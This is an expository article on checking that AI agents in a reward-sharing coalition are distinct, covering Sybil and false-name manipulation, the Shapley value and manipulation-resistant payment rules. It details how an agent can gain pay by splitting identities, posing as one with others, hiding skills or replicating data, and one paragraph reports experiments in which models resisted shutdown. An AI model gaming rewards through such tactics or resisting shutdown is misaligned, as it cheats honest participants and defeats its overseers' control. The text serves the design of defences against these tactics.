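# Verifying that AI agents in a coalition are distinct and not duplicated

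## What makes two agents distinct, and why a duplicate gets paid

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly plans a step, acts through software tools and observes the outcome. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, treat this loop as the difference between an agent and an ordinary prompt. Agents from different companies have begun to work together. When the members of a group have different owners, the group needs a rule for dividing what it earns, and if the shares depend on the number of members, somebody has to check that number. Verifying that agents are distinct means establishing that two names on the list belong to two participants, not to one that signed up twice. Economists study this problem as false-name manipulation, and computer scientists study it as the Sybil attack, in which somebody gains influence or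 reward by appearing under many identifiers.

A coalition is a group of agents that produce something together and divide the reward. Suppose a coalition earns 100 and pays an equal share to each identifier, meaning each name, account or cryptographic key under which a participant appears. Three members with one identifier each receive 33.3. If one of them opens a second account, there are four identifiers and each receives 25. The member with two accounts then collects 50 and the other two get 25 each, although the coalition has produced no more than before.

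A third account would lift the cheat's total to 60, and a tenth to 83.3. The first false name adds 16.7 and the second only 10, so the cheat gains most from the first extra account. Conitzer and Yokoo (2010), in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*, point out that websites' usual defences don't prevent this. A CAPTCHA (a puzzle that people pass easily and programs do not) or a cap on accounts per internet address can stop somebody from registering thousands of names, but not from registering two.

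The risk that someone will duplicate an agent for extra pay depends on who runs the group. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by how much common governance the agents have: one organisation may govern them all, several may join under agreed rules, or the agents may meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. A company that runs every agent has no reason to duplicate one for an extra share, because it would be paying itself. The incentive arises when the shares go to different owners.

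### Four senses of "distinct"

Two agents can differ in one respect and coincide in another, and a check on one respect may leave the others open.

| Sense | Two agents differ in it when | What may still be the same |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | they appear under different names, accounts or keys | everything else, since one running program can hold both keys |
| Instance | two copies of a model are running, each with its own context and memory | the model and the controller |
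| Model | they run on different trained weights, the numbers that fix a model's behaviour | the controller, who can rent two models |
| Controller | a different person, organisation or agent decides for each one and collects its pay | the model, if two firms rent the same one |

Suppose two rival freight companies each send an agent to a coalition, and both agents run on the same commercial model. Each company has a fair claim to its own share because the agents have different controllers. If one trader instead sends two agents that run on models from different developers, a test of the models would classify the agents as distinct, yet both shares would go to the trader. In the equal-split example, the honest members lose money because one controller receives two payments, so having different controllers is the sense of distinctness that matters for dividing a reward. The other three senses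 matter mainly as clues to whether agents share a controller, or because a coalition wants something else from its members, such as independent judgement.

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, make similar distinctions. They separate the model, the configured agent (a model with its standing instructions and tools), the workload (one running process), and the delegated identity, which traces an agent's authority back to a human or an organisation. A workload certificate shows which process is currently connected, but not what that process will do next. Many organisations do not make even the simplest of these distinctions. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures in which 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared API keys, the passwords with which programs call a service, so several instances share one identifier. Counting identifiers can therefore underestimate the number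 of agents as well as overestimate it.

Formal models have the same gap. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent on a blockchain as a record with five entries: an identifier, a set of keys, a list of declared capabilities, a reference to a model and a level of autonomy. Two records can point to the same model, and no entry records who collects the pay.

The controller is usually a person or a company, but it can also be an agent, which makes counting difficult. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine an assistant that spawns seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection, and ask whether the result is one agent or eighteen. They distinguish "thin" identity, which ties each action to a human, from "thick" identity, which separates the agents themselves according to their goals. They illustrate this with twins, Anna and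 Betty. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna for what Betty did will not deter Betty, so the law must treat them as two. But if both are content whenever either of them gets her way, Anna will happily take the blame or pass her assets to Betty, so the law must treat them as one. By the same reasoning, two agents that pool their earnings for a common goal act as one controller, even if the accounts are in two owners' names.

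It is uncertain whether current models side with their own copies in this way. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research, a group that tests the behaviour of AI systems, as a sign that some models extend self-interest to their copies. Palisade told models that a computer hosted the only copy of them, and models that already resisted being shut down then resisted more. This evidence is weak because the prompt also said the model would "never run again", which may have increased resistance even if the models gave no thought to copies.

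### Why software is harder to count than people

Passports and fingerprint readers rely on each person having one body. An agent consists of a file of weights, a container (a package with everything a program needs to run) and a cryptographic key, and anyone who holds these can copy them. Copying the file takes disk space, starting another container takes one command, and a computer can generate a new key in a fraction of a second. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that nobody can enforce the uniqueness of an instance without binding it to hardware. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) states that no deterministic method exists for picking out one agent among thousands with an identical structure.

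An AI agent has no body to identify it, and its behaviour is a poor substitute. The same weights can give different outputs on the same input, and most agents keep no memory between sessions unless somebody adds one, so a check made yesterday gives little to compare an agent against today. Arbel and colleagues add that "copy" is ambiguous. A developer may duplicate the weights alone, the weights with their instructions, or both with the whole conversation so far, and each option copies more of the original's state than the one before. Two instances may also behave alike while pursuing different goals.

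A second instance that is doing work uses additional processors and electricity, but a second name doesn't, because one instance can answer for both names. Most proposed tests exploit this difference.

### Extra work and extra names

A controller can legitimately run a second instance of an agent. A controller who runs one copy to draft contracts and another to check them contributes more than one who only drafts, and may deserve more pay. The coalition loses when it pays for an extra name but gets no additional work.

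Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, makes the line exact for one kind of work, the reporting of evidence. Three analysts predict that a firm will default. If one has read the audited accounts, another has payment data from the banks and the last has interviewed suppliers, their client has three pieces of evidence. If all three argue in different words from the same credit-rating report, the client has one. Bara writes $\Theta$ for the unknown fact, $R$ for the reports already in hand and $Z$ for a new one. The new report is only an extra voice if

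$$I(\Theta; Z \mid R) = 0,$$

which means that somebody who knows $R$ learns nothing more about $\Theta$ from $Z$.

Much agent work falls between a pure copy and a fresh inquiry, because a second reading of the same document can catch what an earlier one missed. Suppose the document itself deviates from the truth with variance $\sigma^2$, and each reading adds an independent error with variance $\nu^2$. Then $m$ readings together have a precision (the inverse of the variance) of

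$$J_m = \frac{1}{\sigma^2 + \nu^2/m}.$$

Averaging more readings reduces the readers' errors but not the document's own error, so the precision can only approach $1/\sigma^2$. If the readers are copies of one model, they also tend to make the same errors, which lowers that limit.

To measure the effect, Bara had a small language model read short memos about fictional companies and estimate their revenue. The errors of repeated readings had a correlation of 0.719. Under the formula, with this figure and Bara's other estimates, any number of rereadings is worth about 1.2 independent reports. A method that treated the rereadings as independent became overconfident. Its 95% intervals contained the true value 94.0% of the time with one report but only 26.3% of the time with 32. When sixteen reports came from sixteen separate documents, the same method did as well as one that tracked the sources.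 A coalition that pays per report would pay in full for 32 rereadings but get little more information than one report provides.

The paymaster cannot tell from the reports alone whether the second is a copy of the first. Suppose each report has a 0.7 probability of being right, yes and no are equally likely beforehand, and both reports are "yes". If the second is a copy, the probability that the answer is yes stays at 0.70. If it is independent, the probability rises to about 0.845. The paymaster sees the same two reports in either case, so no rule that uses only the reports can be right in both. Bara also tried software that groups reports by the similarity of their text. Changing how the evidence was presented shifted the average number of groups by 1.425, while a fourfold change in the number of real sources shifted it by 0.040. Proof of separate work has to come from records of where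 each report originated, which a participant who profits from looking independent has a motive to falsify.

### Splits, replicas and the Shapley value

A controller who wants a second share can create the extra identifier in two basic ways. The first is a split, in which the controller divides one contribution among several identifiers. *Coalitional Games in Open Anonymous Environments* (Yokoo, Conitzer and colleagues, 2005) describes each member by its skills, and a split by how the member distributes those skills among identifiers. For example, an agent that can search and translate signs up once as a searcher and once as a translator. Both identifiers do real work, so an auditor looking for idle members won't find any.

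A replica is a false name that offers the same contribution as an identifier already present. Yokoo and colleagues exclude replicas by assuming that each skill is unique. *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) considers them for resources such as data, which a player can copy and submit under several names. Each copy is worth as much as the original to a group that has neither, and adds nothing to a group that already has one.

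Equal pay per head is a crude reward rule, and a rule that measures contributions looks like a remedy. The best-known one is the Shapley value. It pays each member its average marginal contribution over all orders of joining: line the members up in every possible order, note how much each raises the group's value on arrival, and take the average. For member $i$ of a coalition $N$,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

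Here $v(S)$ is what the members of a set $S$ can produce without the rest, the square bracket is what $i$ adds to them, and the fraction is the share of joining orders in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$. Han and colleagues explain that this is the only rule that pays equal contributors equally, pays out exactly the total, pays nothing to a member who never adds anything, and, when two games are added together, pays each member the sum of their payments from the two.

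Suppose two members earn 100 together and nothing alone. Whoever joins first adds 0 and whoever joins second adds 100, so each member receives 50, the average of what it adds across the two possible orders. *Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has language-model agents bargain on this basis. In one game, an agent loses 1 by pulling a lever so that another can leave through a door and gain 10. Their joint gain is 9, which gives each a Shapley value of 4.5, so the agent that leaves transfers 5.5 to the one that pulled the lever.

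If either member could instead earn the whole 100 alone, whoever arrives first adds 100 and the other adds 0. Each again averages 50, even though one of them is superfluous. Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, propose the Shapley value for training teams of agents and write that duplicating another agent's work yields "near-zero marginal credit". That is true of a duplicate that always arrives last, but the Shapley value also averages in the orders where the duplicate arrives before the original and gets all the credit. If one of the two members adds a replica, each of the three identifiers comes first in a third of the orders and receives 33.3, so the member who controls two of them receives 66.7.

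Under the Shapley value, too, an agent can gain by splitting itself across several identifiers. A rule is false-name-proof if nobody gains by using more than one identifier. Yokoo and colleagues proved that no such rule can both distribute the whole reward and treat interchangeable members equally. A coalition that wants to keep both properties has to find out who is behind each identifier.

### Douceur's case for a trusted authority

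*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) examines how far strangers on a network can verify by themselves that they are distinct. It distinguishes entities, which are the participants and their machines, from identities, which are the lasting labels they present to others. An honest entity presents one identity, while a dishonest one presents as many as it can. The paper makes the defenders' task easier by assuming that every message reaches every honest participant and that nobody can jam the network, so checks that fail under these assumptions will also fail in harsher conditions.

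Without a trusted agency, a participant knows only what it has checked and what others report. It can check directly by setting a task that one entity could not perform alone. To test communication, it can accept only replies that arrive within a short interval. To test storage, it can send each identity a large block of random data and later ask for excerpts. To test computation, it can give each identity a puzzle that takes many computing steps to solve but only one to confirm. Because all three tests measure resources, an entity with five times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as five participants.

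The checker must also test every name at the same time. Otherwise, a single machine can pass under one name on Monday and another on Tuesday, and eventually acquire any number of identities. Storage tests partly avoid this problem, because the checker can keep requesting new excerpts of the stored data and remove any name that fails. But an effective storage test has to fill most of a participant's disk, which leaves little room for its real job.

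Asking existing members to vouch for newcomers does not help much. If a newcomer needs $q$ members to vouch for it, a dishonest group that holds $q$ accepted identities can vouch for any number of invented ones. Honest members can also be fooled, unless they all run their tests at the same time. A weak machine can pass the tests of $q$ members under one name, then those of another $q$ under a second name. With 100 honest members and $q = 10$, it can get ten names accepted from honest members alone.

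Douceur lists what a system without an authority would need: participants with nearly identical resources, tests that all participants run on each other at the same time, and a requirement that more participants vouch for an identity than there are dishonest participants in the whole system. No large network can count on these conditions, so Douceur concludes that it needs an authority to certify identities. The authority may be explicit, like a company that issues certificates, or implicit. CFS, a storage system of the time, derived each machine's identity partly from its internet address, and so depended on the body that allocates addresses. Douceur warns that such a system can lose its protection when somebody changes the address scheme for unrelated reasons.

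A coalition of three agents is small enough to test all its members at once and doesn't need vouchers, so it can meet two of the three conditions. It can't ensure equal resources, because anyone can rent more computing power by the hour. In the equal-split coalition, a member with twice the resources of the others can pass as two agents and take 50 of the 100. Resource tests also measure the wrong sense of "distinct". If two identities solve two puzzles at once, this shows that enough hardware is running for two agents, but not who owns it.

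An authority faces the same choice of what to certify. If it issues one certificate per key, an attacker can get another certificate by generating another key. If it issues one per person or company, it has to ask for proof of identity. Conitzer and Yokoo expected that requiring something like a social security number would make most internet services fail, because users are so unwilling to provide it. Registries of AI agents now face the same tradeoff between preventing duplicates and asking the agents' owners to identify themselves.

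## One agent divides its skills among several names

If a coalition splits its reward equally among accounts, an agent gains from every extra account it adds. If the coalition pays by contribution, an agent that divides its skills among several names may earn more, less or the same, depending on which skills it has and how it divides them. Yokoo and colleagues built a model for calculating these effects and used it to look for reward rules that agents can't exploit by using false names.

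### Why value belongs to skills

Game theorists usually describe a coalition by its characteristic function, which gives the amount that each possible group of agents can earn. This is not enough to work out the effect of a split. Suppose agents 1 and 2 earn 1 together and nothing alone, and agent 2 signs up under two names. Whoever divides the earnings now needs to know what agent 1 could earn with just one of those names. The characteristic function has no entry for that group, and the amount depends on how agent 2 divided its abilities between the names.

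Yokoo and colleagues therefore attach values to sets of skills, where a skill can be an ability or a resource. Let $T$ be the set of all skills that might turn up, and $S_i$ the skills of agent $i$. A function $v$ gives the earnings of every set of skills, and the earnings $w$ of a group $X$ of agents follow from it:

$$w(X) = v\Bigl(\bigcup_{i \in X} S_i\Bigr).$$

Anyone who knows $v$ and the agents' skills can work out $w$, but $w$ is not enough to recover $v$.

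The mechanism designer, who sets the reward rule, knows $T$ and $v$ but not how many agents there are or which skills each one has. The designer divides the earnings based on the skills declared under each name. An agent can't profit by claiming a skill it lacks, because the coalition will find out when it needs that skill. But an agent can split its skills among several names, hide some of its skills, or join with other agents and pose as one. Agents can also combine these moves. For example, an agent with skills $a$ and $b$ and a partner with skill $c$ could submit one name with $a$ and another with $b$ and $c$. Yokoo and colleagues state that combinations of the three moves cover every way a group can submit its skills without declaring the same skill under two names.

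### From one half to two thirds

A client pays 1 for a report that requires three skills: finding documents ($a$), translating them ($b$) and checking the translation ($c$). If any skill is missing, there is no report, so $v(\{a,b,c\}) = 1$ and every smaller set earns 0. Agent 1 can find documents, and agent 2 can translate and check. Neither can earn anything alone, so the Shapley value gives each 1/2.

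Now agent 2 signs up as a translator under one name and as a checker under another. The coalition has three identifiers and needs all of them, so whichever joins last adds 1. Each identifier comes last in two of the six possible orders and therefore receives 1/3. Agent 2 collects 2/3 and agent 1 gets 1/3, although both do the same work as before. Agent 2 could gain more if it had more indispensable skills to distribute, since $k$ names with one skill each would bring it $k/(k+1)$.

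The example also proves the impossibility theorem. Take any rule that pays interchangeable agents equally and pays out all the value. While agent 2 uses one name, the two agents are interchangeable, since each earns nothing alone and completes the set when it joins the other. The rule must pay them 1/2 each. After the split, the three identifiers are interchangeable, so the rule must pay 1/3 each, which gives agent 2 a total of 2/3. Agent 2 therefore gains 1/6 by opening a second account, so the rule is not false-name-proof. The proof does not use the Shapley formula, so another way of measuring contributions will not help if the rule keeps these two properties. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) restates the conflict for the Shapley value in markets for training data, with the same rise from 1/2 to 2/3.

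The designer can't refuse to pay three equal shares, because three independent specialists would submit the same declarations and each would deserve 1/3.

The Shapley value is much harder to manipulate when the list of players is fixed. Basteck and Huettner (2023), in *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value*, consider groups that misreport how much their members contribute. In one example, a company divides the credit for new customers among search, display and email advertising. The managers of search and email might credit email alone with 12 points that the two channels earned jointly. Under the Shapley value, their combined share stays the same as long as display's contributions don't change. A group also can't gain by understating what it could earn by itself. With any fixed number of players other than two, no other rule has both protections while also giving interchangeable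 players equal shares, giving nothing to a player who contributes nothing, and distributing the full total. Neither protection covers Agent 2's split, because it adds a player.

Despite the impossibility theorem, some kinds of game do allow a rule under which no player gains by splitting. In the report example, an agent with two skills is indistinguishable from an agent with one, since neither can earn anything alone. Knudsen and Østerdal (2005), in *Merging and splitting in cooperative games*, study games in which every player earns something alone and adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one. For these games they construct a rule that makes splitting unprofitable. It orders the players by how much the coalition would lose without each of them, smallest loss first, and pays each player what it adds when it joins in that order. If players tie, the rule averages over their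 possible orders.

In one such game, three players earn 1 each alone, 2 in any pair and 9 together. Suppose a single agent controls two of the players but uses one name. The coalition would lose 8 if this larger agent left and 7 if the other agent left, so the larger agent arrives last and receives 8, and the other receives 1. If the larger agent splits into two names, all three players tie and receive 3 each, so its total pay falls from 8 to 6. Under the Shapley value, its pay would have risen from 5 to 6. The new rule prevents the split by paying large agents so much, and it therefore rewards two independent agents who pretend to be one.

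### Splits that lose money

*False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) examines a special case of the skills model in which each agent contributes some amount of a resource, such as time, money or battery power. A group completes the task if its total reaches a quota. In the paper's examples, three agents contribute 2 units each, and one of them may split into two names with 1 unit each. The Shapley value gives that agent the following shares.

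| Units the task needs | Share under one name | Share under two names |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

When the task needs all 6 units, any name can block it, so an agent can demand more with two names than with one. When the task needs 5, the two other agents supply 4 and either of the agent's small names can supply the last unit, so each is decisive in only 2 of the 24 orders of joining. An agent therefore earns more by splitting when the task needs both parts, and less when either part can replace the other.

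Aziz and colleagues prove that splitting into two names can at most double an agent's share in these games. But the worst-case loss grows in proportion to the number of agents, so an agent that splits without first calculating the effect takes a risk.

Yokoo and colleagues show that deciding whether an agent can gain from false names under the Shapley value is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. They suggest that this may deter some manipulation, but it is a weak defence because the result concerns the worst cases. Agent 2 in the report example can easily see its gain. For weighted voting, Aziz and colleagues also give a fast method that works whenever the weights are not too large, and randomised methods for the other cases.

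### Two agents pose as one

Competition between interchangeable skills creates the opposite temptation. Suppose agent 1 can find documents ($a$), while agents 2 and 3 can each translate them ($b$ and $c$), and the client needs one finder and one translator. Then

$$v(\{a,b\}) = v(\{a,c\}) = v(\{a,b,c\}) = 1,$$

and every other set earns 0. Agent 1 adds 1 unless it joins first, so its Shapley value is 2/3. Each translator adds 1 only if it joins second, directly after agent 1, which happens in one order out of six. The translators receive 1/6 each, or 1/3 between them.

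If the translators sign up as a single agent with two skills, the designer sees two identifiers, both required, and pays each 1/2. This raises the translators' joint pay from 1/3 to 1/2 because they no longer compete. A search for duplicate accounts would not expose them, because they use fewer names than there are agents.

Some other well-known rules give the translators an even stronger motive to pose as one agent. The core is the set of divisions under which no group could earn more by leaving. In this game, the only such division gives everything to agent 1, because if agent 2 received anything, agents 1 and 3 could leave and share that amount. Once the translators pose as one agent, the core permits any division. The nucleolus is a rule that picks a single division by keeping the strongest complaint of any group as weak as possible. It now gives the translators half, so their combined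 pay rises from 0 to 1/2.

A rule based only on what groups of agents earn cannot prevent both one agent splitting into several and several agents posing as one. Knudsen and Østerdal prove this for anonymous rules, under which only a player's role in the game affects its pay. If neither manipulation is ever profitable, a group must receive the same total whether its members appear separately or as one. Their proof uses a three-agent game. Alone, agents 1 and 2 earn 1 each and agent 3 earns 2. Together, agents 1 and 2 earn 4, agent 3 and either of the others earn 3, and all three earn 6.

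If agents 1 and 2 merge, the merged agent earns 4 alone, agent 3 earns 2 alone, and together they earn 6. The same two-player game arises when two of three identical agents merge in a game where every group earns 2 per member. The identical agents in that game must receive 2 each, so agent 3 must also receive 2. Agents 1 and 2 are interchangeable, so they must receive 2 each as well. Agents 2 and 3 therefore receive 4 in total.

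Suppose agents 2 and 3 merge instead. The merged agent earns 3 alone, agent 1 earns 1 alone, and together they earn 6. The same game arises when three of four identical agents merge, if groups of up to three earn 1 per member and all four earn 6. Identical agents must receive 1.5 each, so the merged agent must receive 4.5. Agents 2 and 3 would then gain 0.5 by posing as one, which contradicts the assumption. The designer sees the same two-player game in both cases and has to know the agents' skills to tell them apart.

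### Paying the skills

Yokoo and colleagues treat each skill as if it were a separate player. The designer calculates a payment for every skill and pays each name the total for the skills it declared. In the first example, the payment is 1/3 for each of the three skills, so agent 2 collects 2/3 whether it uses one name or two. In the second example, the payment for each translation skill is 1/6 whether the owners use one name or separate names. Moving a skill from one name to another never changes what the designer pays for it, so agents can't gain by using false names or by posing as a single agent. This holds for the Shapley value, the nucleolus and any other payment rule applied to skills.

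The method avoids the impossibility theorem by giving up equal treatment of agents. In the first example, agents 1 and 2 are equally indispensable, but agent 1 receives 1/3 and agent 2 receives 2/3 without having to divide its skills among several names.

Paying for each skill also gives agents a reason to hide skills. Suppose one agent holds both translation skills, $b$ and $c$, in the second example. If it declares both, it receives 1/6 for each, or 1/3 in total. If it declares only $b$, the designer sees one finder and one translator, who need each other, and pays the translator 1/2. Declaring $c$ lowers the payment for $b$ because either skill can substitute for the other. If the designer instead applies the nucleolus to the skills, hiding $c$ raises the agent's pay from 0 to 1/2.

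Hiding a skill can also reduce what the coalition earns. Suppose a report is worth 0.9 with one translation skill and 1 with both. Under the Shapley value applied to skills, an agent would receive about 0.37 if it declared both skills and 0.45 if it declared only one. It would therefore choose to hide a useful skill, and the client would get a worse report.

### The anonymity-proof core

Yokoo and colleagues then list six conditions for a rule that resists all three manipulations.

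- The payment to an identifier depends on its declared skills and on those of the others, and not on anybody's name.
- No group could earn more by leaving than the rule pays it.
- The rule pays out exactly what the coalition earns.
- An agent never gains by hiding skills.
- An agent never gains by splitting its skills among several names.
- Agents never gain by posing as one.

The last two conditions together mean that a group of agents receives the same total whether its members appear under one name or several. Since the overall total is fixed, how the other agents divide their skills among names cannot affect what remains for agent $i$. Agent $i$'s payment therefore depends only on its own skills and the combined skills of everyone else.

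From this Yokoo and colleagues derive the form that any such rule must take. For every set $S$ of skills that agents might declare, the designer chooses a payment $c^S_s$ for each skill $s$ so that

$$\sum_{s \in S'} c^S_s \ge v(S') \ \text{ for every } S' \subset S, \qquad \sum_{s \in S} c^S_s = v(S).$$

The inequality ensures that no set of skills could earn more separately, and the equation ensures that the designer pays out everything. Each identifier receives the sum of the payments for its skills. The designer must also coordinate the choices for different sets $S$ so that no agent gains by hiding a skill. The rules that satisfy these requirements form the anonymity-proof core, and Yokoo and colleagues prove that these are exactly the rules that meet the six conditions.

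In the translation example, such a rule gives the whole reward to the finder whenever at least one translator is present. An agent with both translation skills receives nothing whether it declares both or hides one, so it has no reason to hide a skill. But a translator receives nothing even when no other agent can translate.

In some games no rule meets these conditions. For example, if any two of three skills are enough to earn 1, each pair must receive at least 1. Adding up the three pairs counts every skill twice, so the total would have to be at least 3/2, but only 1 is available. Even when the core has a solution for every set of skills taken separately, it may be impossible to choose solutions that also make hiding unprofitable. The smallest games with this problem have four skills. Yokoo and colleagues therefore define a least anonymity-proof core, which always exists and allows groups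 to receive less than they could earn alone, but by as little as possible. Some groups may then want to leave, but no agent gains by splitting, posing or hiding.

The designer needs a payment for every skill in every possible set, and the number of sets doubles with each additional skill. *A Compact Representation Scheme for Coalitional Games in Open Anonymous Environments* (Ohta, Iwasaki and colleagues, 2006) shortens the list by storing payments only for sets with synergy, whose skills earn more together than in separate parts, and for unions of overlapping sets of this kind. Walle and Kwong, in *Cooperative games in open anonymous environments*, give a five-skill example in which the method cuts 75 payments to 9. In their simulation with 15 skills and 100 randomly chosen synergies, it needed about 3,400 sets on average, roughly a tenth of all possible ones. The 2006 paper also adapts the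 nucleolus to resist the three manipulations. This version always exists, is unique, and lies in the anonymity-proof core whenever that core is not empty.

### Scaling each skill's share

Ohta, Conitzer and colleagues (2008), in *Anonymity-proof Shapley Value*, found a rule that needs only one stored number per skill. The designer first calculates the Shapley value $\mathrm{sh}(s,T)$ of every skill in the full game, as if agents had declared everything in $T$. These values then serve as weights. When the agents actually declare a set $S$, skill $s$ receives

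$$\pi(s,S) = v(S)\cdot\frac{\mathrm{sh}(s,T)}{\sum_{t \in S}\mathrm{sh}(t,T)}.$$

In the translation example the weights are 2/3 for $a$ and 1/6 each for $b$ and $c$. An agent that declares both $b$ and $c$ receives 1/3, as before. If it hides $c$, the weights present are 2/3 and 1/6, and its payment becomes

$$\frac{1/6}{2/3 + 1/6} = \frac{1}{5}.$$

The agent now loses 2/15 of the reward by hiding the skill. The next table compares what an agent with both translation skills receives under each rule when agent 1 supplies the documents.

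| Rule | Declares $b$ and $c$ under one name | Declares them under two names | Declares only $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of agents | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value of skills | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Anonymity-proof core | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anonymity-proof Shapley value | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/5 |

The same holds in every game. Let $A$ be the total weight of the skills an agent declares, $B$ the weight of those it hides, and $C$ the weight of all declared skills, including those of the other agents. The agent receives the fraction $A/C$ of the coalition's earnings, and would receive $(A+B)/(C+B)$ if it declared all its skills. Because $A$ is at most $C$, adding $B$ to both the numerator and the denominator cannot lower the fraction. The coalition's earnings also do not fall when it has more skills, so the agent never gains by hiding one.

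A rule of this kind cannot satisfy all the Shapley axioms. One axiom requires that a skill receive nothing if it adds nothing to the coalition. Ohta and colleagues show that no rule can satisfy this axiom, prevent hiding, and pay out everything the coalition earns. Their counterexample has four skills. Skills $a$ and $b$ earn 1 together, as do $c$ and $d$, and no other pair earns anything. All four together still earn only 1.

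If agents declare $a$, $b$ and $d$, skill $d$ is useless and must receive 0, so $a$ and $b$ receive 1 between them. An agent with $a$, $b$ and $c$ could create this situation by hiding $c$. To remove the incentive to do so, the rule must pay $a$, $b$ and $c$ at least 1 in total when all four skills are declared. The same reasoning applies to every group of three skills. Adding the four inequalities counts each skill's payment three times, so the four payments must total at least 4/3, but the coalition has earned only 1.

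Ohta and colleagues therefore weaken the axiom so that a skill must receive nothing only if it is useless in the full game. In the counterexample, each of the four skills has a weight of 1/4. When $a$, $b$ and $d$ are present, each receives 1/3, and $d$ is paid for work it could have done with an absent skill.

They weaken symmetry in the same way, so that the rule must pay two skills equally only if they are interchangeable in the full game. Under full symmetry, the problem would return if we added a fifth skill $e$ that is useless everywhere. With $a$, $b$, $d$ and $e$ present, $d$ and $e$ are interchangeable, so the rule would have to pay $d$ nothing as well. Similarly, in the translation example, $a$ and $b$ are both indispensable when only those two are present, but $a$ receives 4/5 and $b$ receives 1/5.

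Additivity, the axiom that payments add when two games are added together, holds only when all skills are present. Adding a game that requires all four skills to the four-skill game gives the same values as adding a project that needs $a$ and $b$ to a separate project that needs $c$ and $d$. When $d$ is absent, $c$ earns nothing from either project, so full additivity would make its payment in the original game 0, which would bring back the contradiction.

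Other rules also meet the weakened axioms and prevent hiding, including one that pays skills in a fixed order of priority until the money runs out. Ohta and colleagues single out their own rule by also requiring that, when skills are missing, the largest proportional rise in any remaining skill's pay be as small as possible. In their tests on randomly generated games with 3 to 12 skills, their rule's payments deviated less from the Shapley value of skills than the priority rules' payments did, by around 0.1 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different).

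### What the designer has to know

All these rules assume that the designer knows every skill that might turn up and what every combination earns. With 20 skills there are more than a million combinations. The agent records in *Toward Web 4.0* list declared capabilities, but a designer would still have to find out what each combination is worth.

Yokoo and colleagues note that the designer's list need only be an upper bound, so it can include skills that nobody has. But under the anonymity-proof Shapley value, these extra skills affect payments. An honest agent who has only $b$ receives 1/5, the same as an agent who is hiding $c$, because the designer can't distinguish the two. If $c$ were not on the list, the honest agent would receive 1/2. If the list has $k$ interchangeable translation skills and only one is present, the translator receives $1/(k^2+1)$ of the reward, which is 1/101 when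 $k = 10$.

Each agent's share also depends on how the designer divides abilities into skills. In the first example, the Shapley value of skills gives agent 2 a share of 2/3 because translating and checking count as two skills. If the designer listed them as one, agent 2 would receive 1/2. The rule stops agents from inflating their pay by splitting, but it relies on the designer to decide in advance how many skills each agent's work involves. That choice is largely arbitrary when an agent's abilities are hard to separate, as with a general-purpose language model.

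Yokoo and colleagues also assume that every skill is unique, and leave the case of an agent that declares several copies of a skill to later work. If a translator could duplicate its software and declare the copy as $c$, the copy would translate when called on, so the lie would go undetected. Under the anonymity-proof Shapley value, the translator's pay would rise from 1/5 to 1/3. The protection against hiding skills makes this possible, because a rule that never pays an agent less for declaring more skills cannot penalise it for declaring a copy.

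## One contributor enters the same data several times

Yokoo and colleagues assume that nobody can enter the same skill twice. This assumption fails for data, because a seller can easily copy a file and offer it again from a second account. Han and colleagues study such copying in games with diminishing returns, where a member adds less to a group as the group grows. In one of their examples, hospitals pool medical images to train a model, and each hospital's images help less when the pool is already large.

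They use three definitions:

- **Replication.** A controller replicates $k$ times if it enters one resource under $k+1$ identifiers, the original and $k$ replicas.
- **Replication redundancy.** A replica adds nothing to a group that already has the original or another replica.
- **Replication robustness.** A reward rule is replication-robust if the $k+1$ identifiers together never receive more than the controller would have received under one.

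### Why the Shapley value rewards copies

Suppose two members hold the same dataset, and either copy is enough for the coalition to earn 1. If one member adds a replica, that member's Shapley total rises from 1/2 to 2/3, as in the earlier example with a superfluous member. With $k$ replicas, the total is $(k+1)/(k+2)$, which is 10/11 for nine replicas.

Han and colleagues prove that copying never lowers a member's total Shapley value in a game with diminishing returns. Whichever of the copier's identifiers joins first gets credit for the whole contribution, and the others add nothing. With more identifiers, the first one tends to join earlier, when the group is smaller and the contribution is worth more.

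In their three-member example, a member adds 3 if it joins first, 2 on average if it joins second and 1 if it joins last. Each position is equally likely, so its Shapley value is 2. With one replica, the earlier of its two identifiers comes before both other members with probability 1/2, between them with probability 1/3 and after both with probability 1/6, which raises its total payment to 7/3. A second replica raises it to 5/2. Each replica adds less than the one before, and the payment approaches 3, the amount the member could earn alone.

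Copying doesn't raise a member's pay in every game. If a client needs one finder and one translator, the only translator earns less by entering a replica, just as an agent earns less by splitting two interchangeable translation skills between names. Copying, unlike splitting complementary skills, raises a member's pay when it already competes with others who offer much the same thing.

### The Banzhaf and leave-one-out values

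The Banzhaf value, a common measure of voting power, averages a member's marginal contributions over all groups of the other members instead of over all orders of joining:

$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{|N|-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

This amounts to tossing a coin for each of the other members to decide whether it is in the group. Each of the copier's identifiers adds value only if the other $k$ are all absent, which has probability $1/2^k$. The copier has $k+1$ identifiers, so its total is $(k+1)/2^k$ times its original payment. One replica leaves the total unchanged, two replicas cut it by a quarter and three cut it by half. In the two-member game, the copier receives $(k+1)/2^{k+1}$.

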